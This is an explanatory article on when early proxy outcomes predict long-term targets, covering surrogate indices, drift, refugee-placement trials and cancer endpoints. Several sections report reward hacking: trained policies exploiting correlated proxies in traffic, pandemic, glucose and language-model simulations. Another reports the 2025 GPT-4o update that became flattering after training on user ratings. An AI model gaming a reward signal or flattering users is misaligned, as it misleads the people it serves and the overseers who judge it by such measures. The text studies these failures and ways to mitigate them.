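The favourable and unfavourable results come from different kinds of actions, followed for different lengths of time.

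| Study | Action | When the late outcome was measured | How the long follow-ups came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Changes to personalisation algorithms | 63 days | Sample of tests with 63 days of data |
| Goli and colleagues | More or fewer advertisements | 21 months | One experiment planned to run long |
| Heckman and colleagues | Job training | 18 and 30 months | Trial at 16 centres that volunteered |
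| Bernard and colleagues | Cash, health and education programmes | 5 to 20 years | Large trials with long follow-up |

A change to an algorithm usually stays in place, so whatever made users watch more in the first two weeks is still present in the ninth week. Training and cash transfers end, and their later effects depend on what people do next. Training can also reduce early earnings, as Job Corps did. In the nine development trials, the average error was 0.016 standard deviations for simple programmes and 0.093 for complex ones. The difference fits this explanation, but it was not statistically significant and there were only 16 programmes.

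A study can detect only reversals that appear during its follow-up. Facebook's change still looked good after one month, and the documented reversal appeared in the results after two years. Comparing day 14 with day 63 in that experiment might have shown agreement. The Netflix result therefore supports using two-week outcomes in place of two-month outcomes, but it provides little evidence about using them in place of two-year outcomes.

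Selection can also hide reversals. If teams stop experiments that look bad early, they never find out which ones would have recovered, as YouTube's did. In development economics, researchers usually pay for a long follow-up when the early effects are significant and the researchers expect those effects to last. Bernard and colleagues warn that this may have made the surrogate index look better in their trials than it would elsewhere.

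Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can't validate a surrogate index without running some long experiments. A few can expose a bad proxy, but they can't show that reversals are rare. If a team extends 20 randomly chosen experiments and sees no reversals, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With no reversals in 200 experiments, the limit falls to 1.5%. The random selection has to include experiments the team would otherwise have stopped, since those are the ones in which a harmful early result might have turned into a benefit.

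## What happens when a policy is optimised hard on the proxy

Most of the evidence so far concerns changes people designed because they expected them to help. A policy trained on a proxy chooses actions because they score well on it, and a thorough search can find actions that are rare in past records. An R-squared calculated from those records is weak evidence that the proxy predicts the later outcome for such actions.

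*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The target is short journeys, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Under normal driving, journeys tend to be shorter when the average speed is higher. But a policy trained on average speed stopped a self-driving car permanently on the slip road. Traffic on the motorway no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so the average speed rose, while the cars stuck on the slip road never arrived. Human drivers almost never stop there indefinitely, so such cases had almost no influence on the original correlation.

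Laidlaw and colleagues call this reward hacking and define it relative to a base policy, the behaviour the designers had in mind, or had data on, when they chose the proxy. A proxy is correlated if it correlates positively with the target across the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves less of the target than the base policy does.

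A policy can meet this standard without being the best one. In the two-town example, placing people by coin toss gives an average of 16.5 months of work. Sending everyone to the coast because of a proxy (16 months) would therefore count as reward hacking, but sending everyone inland (17 months) would not, even though the best rule achieves 19.

### What R-squared guarantees about a new policy

To see how much a correlation from past behaviour can guarantee, we need a measure of how far the new policy departs from that behaviour. Call each combination of a person, a situation and an action a case, and let w be how often the case arises under the new policy divided by how often it arose in the past. The chi-squared divergence is

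χ² = E[(w − 1)²],

where E is the average over past cases. It is zero if nothing changes. If the new policy always takes an action that past decision-makers took at random in a share e of cases, then χ² = 1/e − 1.

Now rescale S and Y so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under past behaviour, and let R be their correlation. As before, regress Y on S:

Y = R × S + residual.

Under past behaviour, the residual has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − R². Let g be the average of S under the new policy, which is the proxy gain in standard deviations. Then

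gain in Y = R × g + E[(w − 1) × residual].

The last term is the missed effect. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is never larger in size than the product of the two root mean squares, so

gain in Y ≥ R × g − √(1 − R²) × √χ².

With an R-squared of 0.90, the right-hand side is positive only if g exceeds about 0.33 × √χ². Setting χ² = 1 gives the earlier limit for an even split between two actions.

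Laidlaw and colleagues prove a similar result by splitting the proxy, instead of the target, into a predicted part and a remainder:

gain in Y ≥ (1/R) × (g − √(1 − R²) × √χ²).

This lowers the threshold slightly, to 0.32 × √χ². The table shows what it requires when the new policy always takes one action.

| Share of past cases with that action | √χ² | Proxy gain needed at an R-squared of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
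| 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.32 sd |
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 0.95 sd |
| 1 in 100 | 9.95 | 3.1 sd |
| None | Infinite | No guarantee |

In the earlier example where an R-squared of 0.90 led to the wrong town, a coin toss had decided past placements. Sending everyone inland raises the average early score by half a point, or 0.05 standard deviations. This gain is far below 0.32 standard deviations, so the guarantee does not apply, and the later score falls by half a point.

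The ratio g/√χ² is the correlation between the changes in frequency, w, and the proxy across past cases. A policy that changes behaviour a lot for a small proxy gain therefore has a low ratio and no guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that the same case would still lead to the same outcomes, which may not be true if conditions have changed for reasons unrelated to the policy.

### Four simulations

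Laidlaw and colleagues tested the theory with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that score well. Besides traffic, they used three other realistic simulations:

- In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits their political cost.
- In the glucose simulation, the policy gives insulin to a patient with diabetes. The target is the patient's health, and the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
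- In the language-model test, the policy writes responses. The proxy is the score from a small model trained to predict which responses people prefer, and the target is the score from a model over 100 times larger.

In all four, the proxy correlated positively with the target under the base policy. The table gives the median target score over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

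| | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with a penalty for departing from the base policy | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tried |

Policies trained on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy every time. Adding a penalty for moving away from the base policy, proportional to √χ², made them better than the base policy in each case. The penalised policies achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. A policy that has to stay near the base policy would probably gain little if the best behaviour is far from it.

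The choice of which differences from the base policy to penalise also matters. Developers of language models usually penalise differences in actions, but when decisions repeat, small differences in action can add up to a large difference in results. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time took the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in actions alone did not improve on the base policy in the glucose or pandemic simulations. The penalty that succeeded also covered differences in the situations the policy led to.

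These results somewhat favour the penalty, because the researchers used the target score to choose its strength. In traffic, a penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave a score of −54, almost as bad as no penalty. In the glucose simulation, the strongest penalty they tried gave −113, worse than the base policy. In theory, a penalty that strong should have kept the policy from doing worse than the base policy, but the training method only estimates the divergence and does not always find the best policy.

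The language-model test also shows that it is hard to find a safe target to optimise. The researchers found that, with enough optimisation, a policy could exploit the larger model's score too, so they did not train a policy on it.

### Optimising against the worst possible target

A correlation with the proxy is compatible with many different targets. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible on the worst of them. For a given correlation R, they find that the lowest possible gain in the target is

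R × g − √(1 − R²) × √(χ² − g²).

If √χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.5, an R-squared of 0.90 guarantees a target gain of at least 0.16 standard deviations by the first formula above, 0.19 by Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem and 0.20 by this formula. The proxy gain must still exceed 0.32 × √χ² to guarantee any improvement in the target. This formula gives the exact worst case, so only more information about the target could lower that threshold.

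In the same simulations, the new method was competitive on the actual target. It also achieved better worst-case scores than the earlier penalty, as expected, since it optimises those scores directly. Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method had undertrained its estimate of the divergence, so its policies still reached cases that the base policy never produced. Longer training made this less common.

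The method needs a value for R, which a team cannot measure without target data. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case score: 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose and 0.4 for the language model. These values are settings of the method rather than measured correlations. A variant that assumes the target is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and braking, lost some of its advantage when the target included a feature that was not among them.

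Another approach is to collect new information where the proxy is most likely to fail. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) compare results under the proxy-trained policy with results under a reference policy, and ask which are better. They then correct the proxy, mainly by lowering its score for the rejected behaviour, and retrain. This matched or beat every alternative they tried in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations and a small grid game. But the answers came from the simulated target, and human judges might not notice harm that takes years to appear. In the glucose simulation, training for longer on the repaired proxy eventually made results worse again.

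### Lucky estimates and gamed metrics

A policy trained on a proxy can do worse than expected for two reasons. The first is the winner's curse, in which the policy picks actions whose estimated effects are too high by chance. Suppose ten towns are equally good, and the estimate for each has a standard error of 2 months. The town with the highest estimate will appear about 3 months better than average, although moving people there gains nothing. This can happen even when the team trains the policy on the target itself.

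*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* found apparent gains of around 60% in the simulated refugee system where no placement could affect employment. Its survey of the journal *Management Science* identified 55 papers that estimated a model, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement. In 53 of them, the reported improvement relied on a model's predictions of what would have happened under other decisions, and 35 used the same model that was used to choose the decisions. Many defended this by citing the model's accuracy, but a model that is accurate on past cases can be wrong about the unusual ones that an optimiser selects.

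The second reason is that a policy can exploit the proxy, producing a real gain in the early outcome but none in the later one. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe called this "metric gaming". A company might find that users who are active at 7 days tend to be active at 60 days, and then send notifications every 7 days. The first notification would bring people back just in time for the early measurement. Activity at day 7, which used to be a sign of interest in the product, may then be only a response to the notification. A placement service could make the same mistake by favouring towns where seasonal jobs are available at day 90.

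Testing the policy on new people and measuring the early outcome again can distinguish the two problems. If the predicted gain came from lucky estimates, the early outcome will improve less than predicted. If the policy exploits the proxy, the early outcome may improve exactly as predicted, and the failure will show only in the target outcome. Better estimates of the effect on S therefore help with the winner's curse but not with exploitation.

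### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become flattering and too ready to agree. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. Its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

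A rating given moments after an answer is an early outcome, and lasting benefit to the user is the target. OpenAI's account shows that a model can do well on short-term measures and still behave in a way its developer considers bad enough to reverse. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI did not report the effect of the ratings alone. OpenAI also did not report how strongly ratings had correlated with lasting benefit, or measure any lasting harm, so the case is consistent with the theory of correlated proxies but does not test it.

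### Rules with few actions

Simple rules, however, may have little room to exploit a proxy. A rule that only chooses between two towns can't do anything like stopping a car on a slip road. Sigerson and colleagues' participants also thought that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs.

The arithmetic partly supports this objection. If past decision-makers chose at random among K equally likely actions, any rule that picks one action per person has χ² = K − 1, however complex it is. With two towns and an R-squared of 0.90, a rule that raises the early outcome can lower the target by at most 0.32 standard deviations compared with a coin toss. If the standard deviation of months worked is 12, that is 3.8 months.

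But a limit on the loss does not guarantee a gain, even when the policy has few actions to choose from. The wrong-town example has only two, and Thumbtack's same-day signal tended to favour the worst of five messages.

When decisions repeat, even a short list of actions allows many different sequences. The pandemic policy described by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues has only three possible actions at each step, but it acts 192 times, which allows about 10⁹¹ sequences. The policy trained on the proxy kept strict lockdowns in place even when infections were low. A rule that decides each day whether to send a notification has 128 possible schedules for a week. If a coin toss had made these decisions in the past, each schedule would have had a 1 in 128 chance of occurring. A policy that always used one particular schedule would need to raise the proxy by 3.6 standard deviations for the guarantee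 to apply at an R-squared of 0.90.

Having few actions does not prevent the winner's curse either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* gives an example with two locations, A and B, and one characteristic, x, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The outcome is b × x in both locations, so placement makes no difference. But nearly everyone in the data went to B, so there is little evidence on whether x matters everywhere or only in B. A common regression method that favours small coefficients predicts b × x in B and half of that in A. The resulting rule sends people with a negative x to A, with a predicted average gain of 0.2 × b over sending everyone to B, when the true gain is zero. The model is still accurate on new data from the same source, because almost all of those people went to B too, and a second model fitted to that data would repeat the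 error.

A proxy is easier to check when there are few actions and past decision-makers used each one often. If a coin toss assigned people to two towns, about half of them went where the new rule would have sent them, and their outcomes are on record. For a 60-day notification schedule, there may be no record of anyone who received the schedule the new rule would choose.

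## When the relationship between the outcomes changes over time

Even a rule with few actions and plentiful records is learned from old data. By the time a placement service has three-year records, the newcomers, employers and towns may have changed. Comparability, the condition that the early outcome predicts the target in the same way in both sets of data, may therefore no longer hold when a team uses its proxy, even if it held when the team fitted it.

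### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example for the placement service | When the service can notice |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Fewer newcomers speak the local language | On arrival, if it records language |
| What the early outcome measures | The day-90 count starts to include a few hours of casual work | As soon as someone looks at the jobs |
| How the early outcome leads to the target | Employers stop giving temporary staff permanent posts | When later outcomes arrive |
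| The actions | The inland town closes its language school | At once, if the town reports it |

The best decision can change when the mix of people changes, even if the effect on each group stays the same. In the two-town example, going inland adds 6 months of work for speakers of the local language and subtracts 4 for the others. When half of the newcomers are speakers, sending everyone inland gains an average of 1 month over sending everyone to the coast. When only 30% are speakers, it loses an average of 1 month (0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4). A rule that uses language needs no correction, but a service that doesn't record language could mistake the change for a decline in the inland town. Online platforms face a similar problem. Sigerson and colleagues report that short experiments can over-represent very active users, and that the user base shifts as new people join.

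A change in how the early outcome is measured alters its relationship to the later outcome. If casual work starts to count as a job, recorded early employment rises but later employment doesn't, so each recorded job predicts fewer months of later work. In cancer care, more sensitive scans can find a growing tumour sooner, which shortens the recorded time to progression without shortening patients' lives.

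An action can change even when its name stays the same. The workshop participants warned that an index built from old notification experiments goes out of date as companies try new kinds of notification. An algorithm that trains on its own results also changes, even if nobody edits it.

A change in how the early outcome leads to the target is the hardest to notice, because the early data may look the same as before.

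### The same R-squared and the opposite decision

Suppose a job-search course adds 10 points to an early score S and costs the equivalent of 5 units of the target Y. If each point of S is worth 0.8 units of Y, the course produces a net gain of 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3 units. If each point is worth 0.4, it produces a net loss of 1 unit. The course breaks even when a point is worth 0.5.

R-squared may be 0.90 in both periods. Suppose that, among people who received the same action, S has a standard deviation of 30.

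| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one point of S | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Variance of Y that S predicts | 576 | 144 |
| Remaining variance of Y | 64 | 16 |
| R-squared | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gain from the course | +3 | −1 |

For a straight-line prediction, the value of a point is the slope of the line, which equals the correlation times the standard deviation of Y divided by that of S. Here the standard deviation of Y halves and the correlation stays the same, so the value of a point halves too. If the remaining variance had stayed at 64, R-squared would have fallen to 0.69. The team could have told from the drop that something had changed, but not that the course had become a loss. A team that monitors a proxy should therefore track the slope and compare it with the break-even value.

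Collecting new early outcomes would not reveal the problem, because the team would again find that the course adds 10 points to S and would still multiply those points by 0.8.

### A stale target or an imperfect proxy

A team in a changing world can use old records of the right outcome or recent records of a substitute. In their 2023 study of Dutch asylum seekers, Bansak and colleagues worked out how the two compare when conditions change through many small random shocks. An older cohort has both outcomes on record, a more recent one has only the early outcome, and the task is to predict Y for people arriving now. Let κ, a number between 0 and 1, be the strength of the shocks that separate the two past cohorts. Leaving out small terms and an error that affects every method equally, the mean squared errors are

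waiting for the target: κ × Var(Y | X)

predicting the target from S and X: κ × Var(Y | S, X)

using the early outcome alone: gap + κ × Var(Y − S | X).

Var(Y | X) is the variance of Y among people with the same characteristics, and the other variances are defined the same way. The gap is the average squared difference between expected Y and expected S, after rescaling S to match Y as closely as possible.

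A high R-squared helps here. If S explains 60% of the variation in Y that remains once X is known, predicting Y from S and X removes 60% of the error that the shocks cause when the team waits. Using the early outcome alone can be better or worse than waiting. Suppose the three variances are 100, 40 and 45, and the gap is 10. Waiting then has an error of 100κ and the early outcome alone has an error of 10 + 45κ, so the early outcome alone is better only when κ is above about 0.18.

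In the Dutch data, employment in the first year predicted employment over two years with an R-squared of 0.625, partly because the two-year period includes the first year. Records also became less useful for prediction within a year. When the researchers used background characteristics to predict two-year employment for people who arrived between June 2016 and May 2017, models trained on other arrivals from the same year explained 12.6% of the variation, while models trained on the previous year's arrivals explained 8.1%.

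To make the problem harder, the researchers then weakened the proxy by shuffling half of the one-year outcomes, and made the old records less relevant by shuffling the characteristics of half the people in them. The table gives mean squared errors in thousandths.

| | Waiting | One-year outcome alone | Prediction from both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual data | 10.1 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| Weaker proxy | 10.1 | 13.6 | 9.8 |
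| Less relevant old records | 12.6 | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| Both | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.2 |

Combining the outcomes gave the smallest error every time, though the advantage nearly disappeared when both problems were present. The benchmark was a model fitted to all the data, including the newest arrivals, because nobody can observe how one person would have fared in every region.

The theory assumes that one shock does not tend to undo the one before. A temporary pandemic violates this assumption. The most recent cohort then comes from an exceptional year, so the older records may be the better guide. Bansak and colleagues give this as a case where one might prefer the old target data, but a service doesn't know during a pandemic how soon the old conditions will return.

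### The Swiss placement trial

A randomised trial in Switzerland, reported by Bansak and colleagues in September 2026, tested a placement model under these conditions. The State Secretariat for Migration assigns refugees to the country's 26 cantons. Between January 2020 and June 2023, it randomly divided cases (individuals or families) into two groups. For one group, placement officers saw a canton recommended by an algorithm. For the other, they saw a canton drawn at random, which approximated the usual procedure. Neither officers nor refugees knew where the recommendations came from, and officers followed about 97% of them.

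The groups had separate but identical quotas for cantons and nationalities, so the algorithm couldn't succeed by sending more people to strong labour markets, only by better choosing who went where.

The model was trained on the trial's primary outcome, the share of months a person worked in the first three years, and used no early proxy. The analysis covered the first 2,000 cases with complete three-year records. Effects in the table are in percentage points.

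| Outcome | Usual procedure | Effect of the algorithm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 36 months worked, all cases | 22.3% | +2.2 (0.05 to 4.3) |
| Share of 36 months worked, cases placed in 2022–2023 | 22.3% | +3.9 (1.1 to 6.7) |
| Any adult working in month 36, all cases | 47.7% | +5.2 (1.1 to 9.2) |
| Any adult working in month 36, cases placed in 2022–2023 | 48.4% | +5.5 (0.2 to 10.8) |
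| Any adult worked at some point in 36 months, all cases | 60.9% | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| Any adult held one job for six months or more, all cases | 40.2% | +5.6 (1.5 to 9.6) |

An early measurement would have missed the gain in employment. Employment in the two groups was almost the same through the first year and then diverged, with the largest difference at month 36. People placed by the usual procedure worked in only 7% of the months in their first year, so there was little early employment for a better placement to influence. A government that judged the algorithm after six or twelve months might have abandoned it. Measuring only whether a person had ever worked would also have been a poor guide, because the clearest gains were in jobs that lasted.

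This evidence is good but not overwhelming. The interval for the primary outcome only just excludes zero, and the researchers had not specified the month-36 measure in advance.

### Learning about the pandemic too late

The trial also shows the weakness of training on an outcome that takes a long time to observe. For cases placed in 2020 and 2021, the effect on the primary outcome was indistinguishable from zero. The effect for later cases was 4.6 points larger, and the difference was statistically significant with adjustment for background characteristics (p = 0.039) but not without it (p = 0.070). The researchers had not planned this comparison either, though they had warned in their analysis plan that the pandemic might weaken the model.

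In both periods, the algorithm moved people to cantons that it ranked highly for them. During the pandemic, people placed in the cantons it ranked highest did no better than people placed in cantons it ranked somewhat lower. Among the later cases, people placed in higher-ranked cantons worked more. The model predicted an average gain of 3.0 points for those later cases, close to the 3.9 they achieved. The researchers attribute the difference between the periods to the model's pre-pandemic training data.

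The team retrained the model roughly every quarter, but retraining couldn't remove the three-year lag. In January 2022, the newest complete records were for people placed at the end of 2018, and 22 of the 36 months they covered fell during the pandemic disruption. The training data was therefore accumulating information about the pandemic just before Switzerland lifted most of its restrictions that February.

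The month-36 results complicate this explanation. The effect was 5.2 points for all cases and 5.5 for the later ones, which implies roughly 4.7 for those placed in 2020 and 2021. That estimate is based on fewer than 800 cases, so it is too uncertain to establish a gain. But it suggests that the pandemic may have delayed the benefit of a good placement, as well as making the model's rankings less accurate.

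The trial does not show what a policy trained on a proxy would have done, because no group received one. A model trained on first-year employment could have responded to the pandemic sooner. It would also have recommended different cantons, perhaps ones where people found jobs quickly but didn't keep them. The near-zero early effects of the target-trained model don't show which difference would have mattered more. The researchers list shorter-horizon proxies as a priority for future trials.

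In the May 2026 paper on American refugee matching, Bansak and colleagues checked whether estimated gains depended on the evaluation method. They varied the estimators, the prediction models and the assignment procedure, but used the same kind of yes-or-no employment outcome in every version. The paper therefore provides no evidence on whether a longer or shorter horizon would have led to better placements. The closest evidence is the Dutch comparison, which relied on simulated placements and a proxy that made up half of the target.

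### Better treatment after the early outcome

In medicine, the link between early and late outcomes can weaken because later treatment improves. *Role of Survival Post-Progression in Phase III Trials of Systemic Chemotherapy* (Hotta, Kiura and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 70 trials of initial chemotherapy for advanced lung cancer that began between 1988 and 2007. Median overall survival rose by about 11 days per year. About 9 of those days came after the cancer progressed and about 2 came before.

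Longer survival after progression can affect the proxy in two ways. One is by adding noise. Suppose patients live an average of 5 months before progression and 3 months after it, the two periods are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation equal to its average. Progression-free survival then predicts overall survival with an R-squared of 25/(25 + 9), or 0.74. If better treatment extends the average second period to 12 months, the R-squared falls to 25/(25 + 144), or 0.15. A drug that delays progression by 2 months still adds 2 months of life if it doesn't change what happens after progression. In a trial with 200 patients in each group, that gain would be 3.4 times its standard error when the second period averages 3 months, but 1.5 times when it averages 12, so the trial could easily miss a real benefit.

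Later treatment can also remove the benefit. If patients in the comparison group receive the new drug once their cancer has progressed, and it then helps them just as much, both groups live equally long, and a month of delayed progression no longer predicts any difference in survival. A decision-maker cannot tell from a fall in R-squared whether later treatment has added noise or removed the benefit. The early outcome still indicates which treatment is better for survival in the first case, but not in the second.

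Hotta and colleagues provide stronger evidence that survival after progression lengthened than that progression-free survival became a worse proxy for overall survival. Across trial arms, the R-squared between median progression-free and overall survival was 0.33 in the earliest trials, 0.42 in the middle period and 0.23 in the latest, and these differences were not statistically significant. The R-squared between survival after progression and overall survival rose from 0.44 to 0.91. However, the researchers calculated survival after progression by subtracting median progression-free survival from median overall survival, so part of that correlation comes from the calculation itself. They also compared median survival times rather than treatment effects, and had no data on later treatments.

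Patients with ovarian cancer often live long after their disease progresses. *Assessment of Progression-Free Survival as a Surrogate End Point of Overall Survival* analysed 17 trials with 11,029 patients and found that progression-free and overall survival were highly correlated across patients, but that treatment effects on the two outcomes had a low correlation. Treatment after progression is a plausible reason, though the correlations alone can't establish it.

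New treatments do not always weaken a proxy. In advanced soft-tissue sarcoma, *Surrogacy of intermediate endpoints for overall survival in randomized controlled trials* found that the R-squared between effects on progression-free survival and effects on overall survival was 0.46 in trials published before 2012 and 0.59 in later ones. With about 20 trials in total, the rise could be chance, but there is no sign of a decline. In colon cancer, researchers had used 18 older trials to validate three-year survival without recurrence as a proxy for five-year overall survival. According to *Adjuvant Chemotherapy for Stage II Colon Cancer*, the proxy was validated again in eight newer trials.

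A team therefore has to recheck whether its own proxy still predicts the later outcome, rather than assume either way. This check takes longer as treatment improves. *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* cites advice to follow colon-cancer patients for six to eight years to confirm a survival benefit, partly because patients now live longer after a recurrence.

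### Keeping the evidence current

Continuing to randomise some decisions is the most direct way to learn whether actions still have the same effects. A service can follow its rule for most people and assign a small share by chance, as the *Boston Globe* did when it mixed randomness into its second round of offers. In the two-town example, the best rule yields 19 months of work and a coin toss yields 16.5. Tossing a coin for a tenth of newcomers would therefore reduce work by an average of 0.25 months per newcomer.

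The harder problem is sample size. If months worked have a standard deviation of 12, estimating the effect of going inland with a standard error of 1 month takes 576 randomised people in each language group. If a tenth of arrivals are randomised, that means waiting for about 11,500 newcomers. A large platform can collect such a sample in hours, but a small resettlement agency may need years, during which the effect could change again.

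By randomising actions, researchers can soon detect a change in an action's effect on the early outcome, but they can detect a change in its effect on the later outcome only after the usual wait for that outcome.

With a long-running comparison group, a team keeps some people on the old procedure and compares their later outcomes with everyone else's. The result includes every consequence of the new policy for those outcomes, even those the proxy missed. The Swiss trial did this with half of its cases. But on platforms, the policy often changes while the comparison is running. Sigerson and colleagues note that the result then reflects a sequence of updates, making it hard to tell what each contributed or what the final version would have achieved alone. Platforms also reserve these groups mostly for their most important changes, because they are expensive to maintain and withhold improvements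 from some users.

Retraining can correct only for changes that appear in the new data. For a model trained on the target, those data arrive after the full delay, as in Switzerland. Retraining a model on a surrogate index can quickly update the estimated effect of actions on the early outcome, but the formula that converts that outcome into the target is still the old one. In the job-search example, retraining would leave the outdated value of 0.8 in place.

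A team can update part of the formula sooner if it records outcomes in between. The 2023 paper on the Dutch data describes a chain of predictions that a placement service could use as follows:

1. Use the newest people with three-year records to predict the three-year outcome from the first two years.
2. Use the newest people with two-year records to predict that result from the first year.
3. Use the newest people with one-year records to predict it from what the service knows on arrival.

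Only the first step in the chain needs records old enough to include the target outcome. If early jobs stop lasting into a second year, the model can therefore adjust after two years instead of three, but adjusting to a change that affects only the third year still takes three years.

Statistical tests can also check for drift in general. With the Dutch data, Bansak and colleagues trained a model to guess which of two successive years a record came from, using the person's characteristics and outcomes. It was right 77% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common year. This is clear evidence of change, but a shift in nationalities that affects no placement decision could produce it as easily as a shift in how early jobs lead to later ones. Checking whether each action's predicted gain still matches its actual gain is more relevant to the decision.

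That check can't be done until the target outcome has been observed, and people may not complete it or act on it. Kemp and Prasad describe a follow-up of 36 cancer drugs that American regulators had approved on surrogate outcomes between 2004 and 2008. After a median of 4.4 years, five had improved overall survival in a randomised trial, 18 had failed to, and the effect of the other 13 on survival was still unknown. Of the drugs with no clear benefit for survival or quality of life, regulators had withdrawn approval for only one.

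*Challenges in employing overall survival as a primary outcome in ovarian cancer* (Siegler and Matanes, 2026) describes a more recent case of the same delay. Regulators approved niraparib in April 2020 as maintenance treatment for advanced ovarian cancer because it extended progression-free survival. Four years later, the final results showed no difference in overall survival. Until then, doctors had to decide without those results whether to prescribe the drug.

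### Pooling past experiments

Companies with many completed experiments can learn how effects usually develop, instead of relying on a formula fitted to individual users. *Many Hands Make Light Work*, published in October 2026, does this with a collection of 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash. To predict a new experiment's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days, the method works as follows:

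1. Calculate the average effect on each day of every past experiment.
2. Find the past experiments whose early effects most resemble those of the new one.
3. Among these, fit a line that predicts the day-55 effect from the early effects.
4. Apply that line to the new experiment.

The pooled method avoids some of the assumptions behind a surrogate index. A discount still running after day 20 violates surrogacy because it keeps affecting orders directly. The pooled method can allow for this if the treatments in similar past experiments also kept running. It is also less exposed to swings in ordering that affect treated and untreated users alike. In the DoorDash data, effects varied less over time than outcome levels did. Adding the untreated group's outcome levels to the prediction made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.36), although that doesn't prove they never matter. The paper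 reports that the pooled method made more accurate predictions on DoorDash's experiments than competing methods did.

Sigerson and colleagues describe another 2026 method, from Meta, which uses past experiments to isolate the changes in early outcomes that random assignment caused. It then estimates how those changes relate to long-run results, so that differences between heavy and light users don't distort the relationship.

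Pooling, as in the DoorDash method, still assumes that past and new experiments are draws from the same population. A new kind of product or a lasting change in the market would violate that assumption. The method also fits its line to estimated effects, so noise shared by the early and late estimates can distort the line. Matching on early effects cannot detect a change in what those effects are worth in the long run. In the job-search example, the course adds 10 points to S in both periods, so the closest matches could all be old experiments in which each point was worth 0.8. Matching on date as well would favour recent experiments, but the most recent have no long-run results yet.
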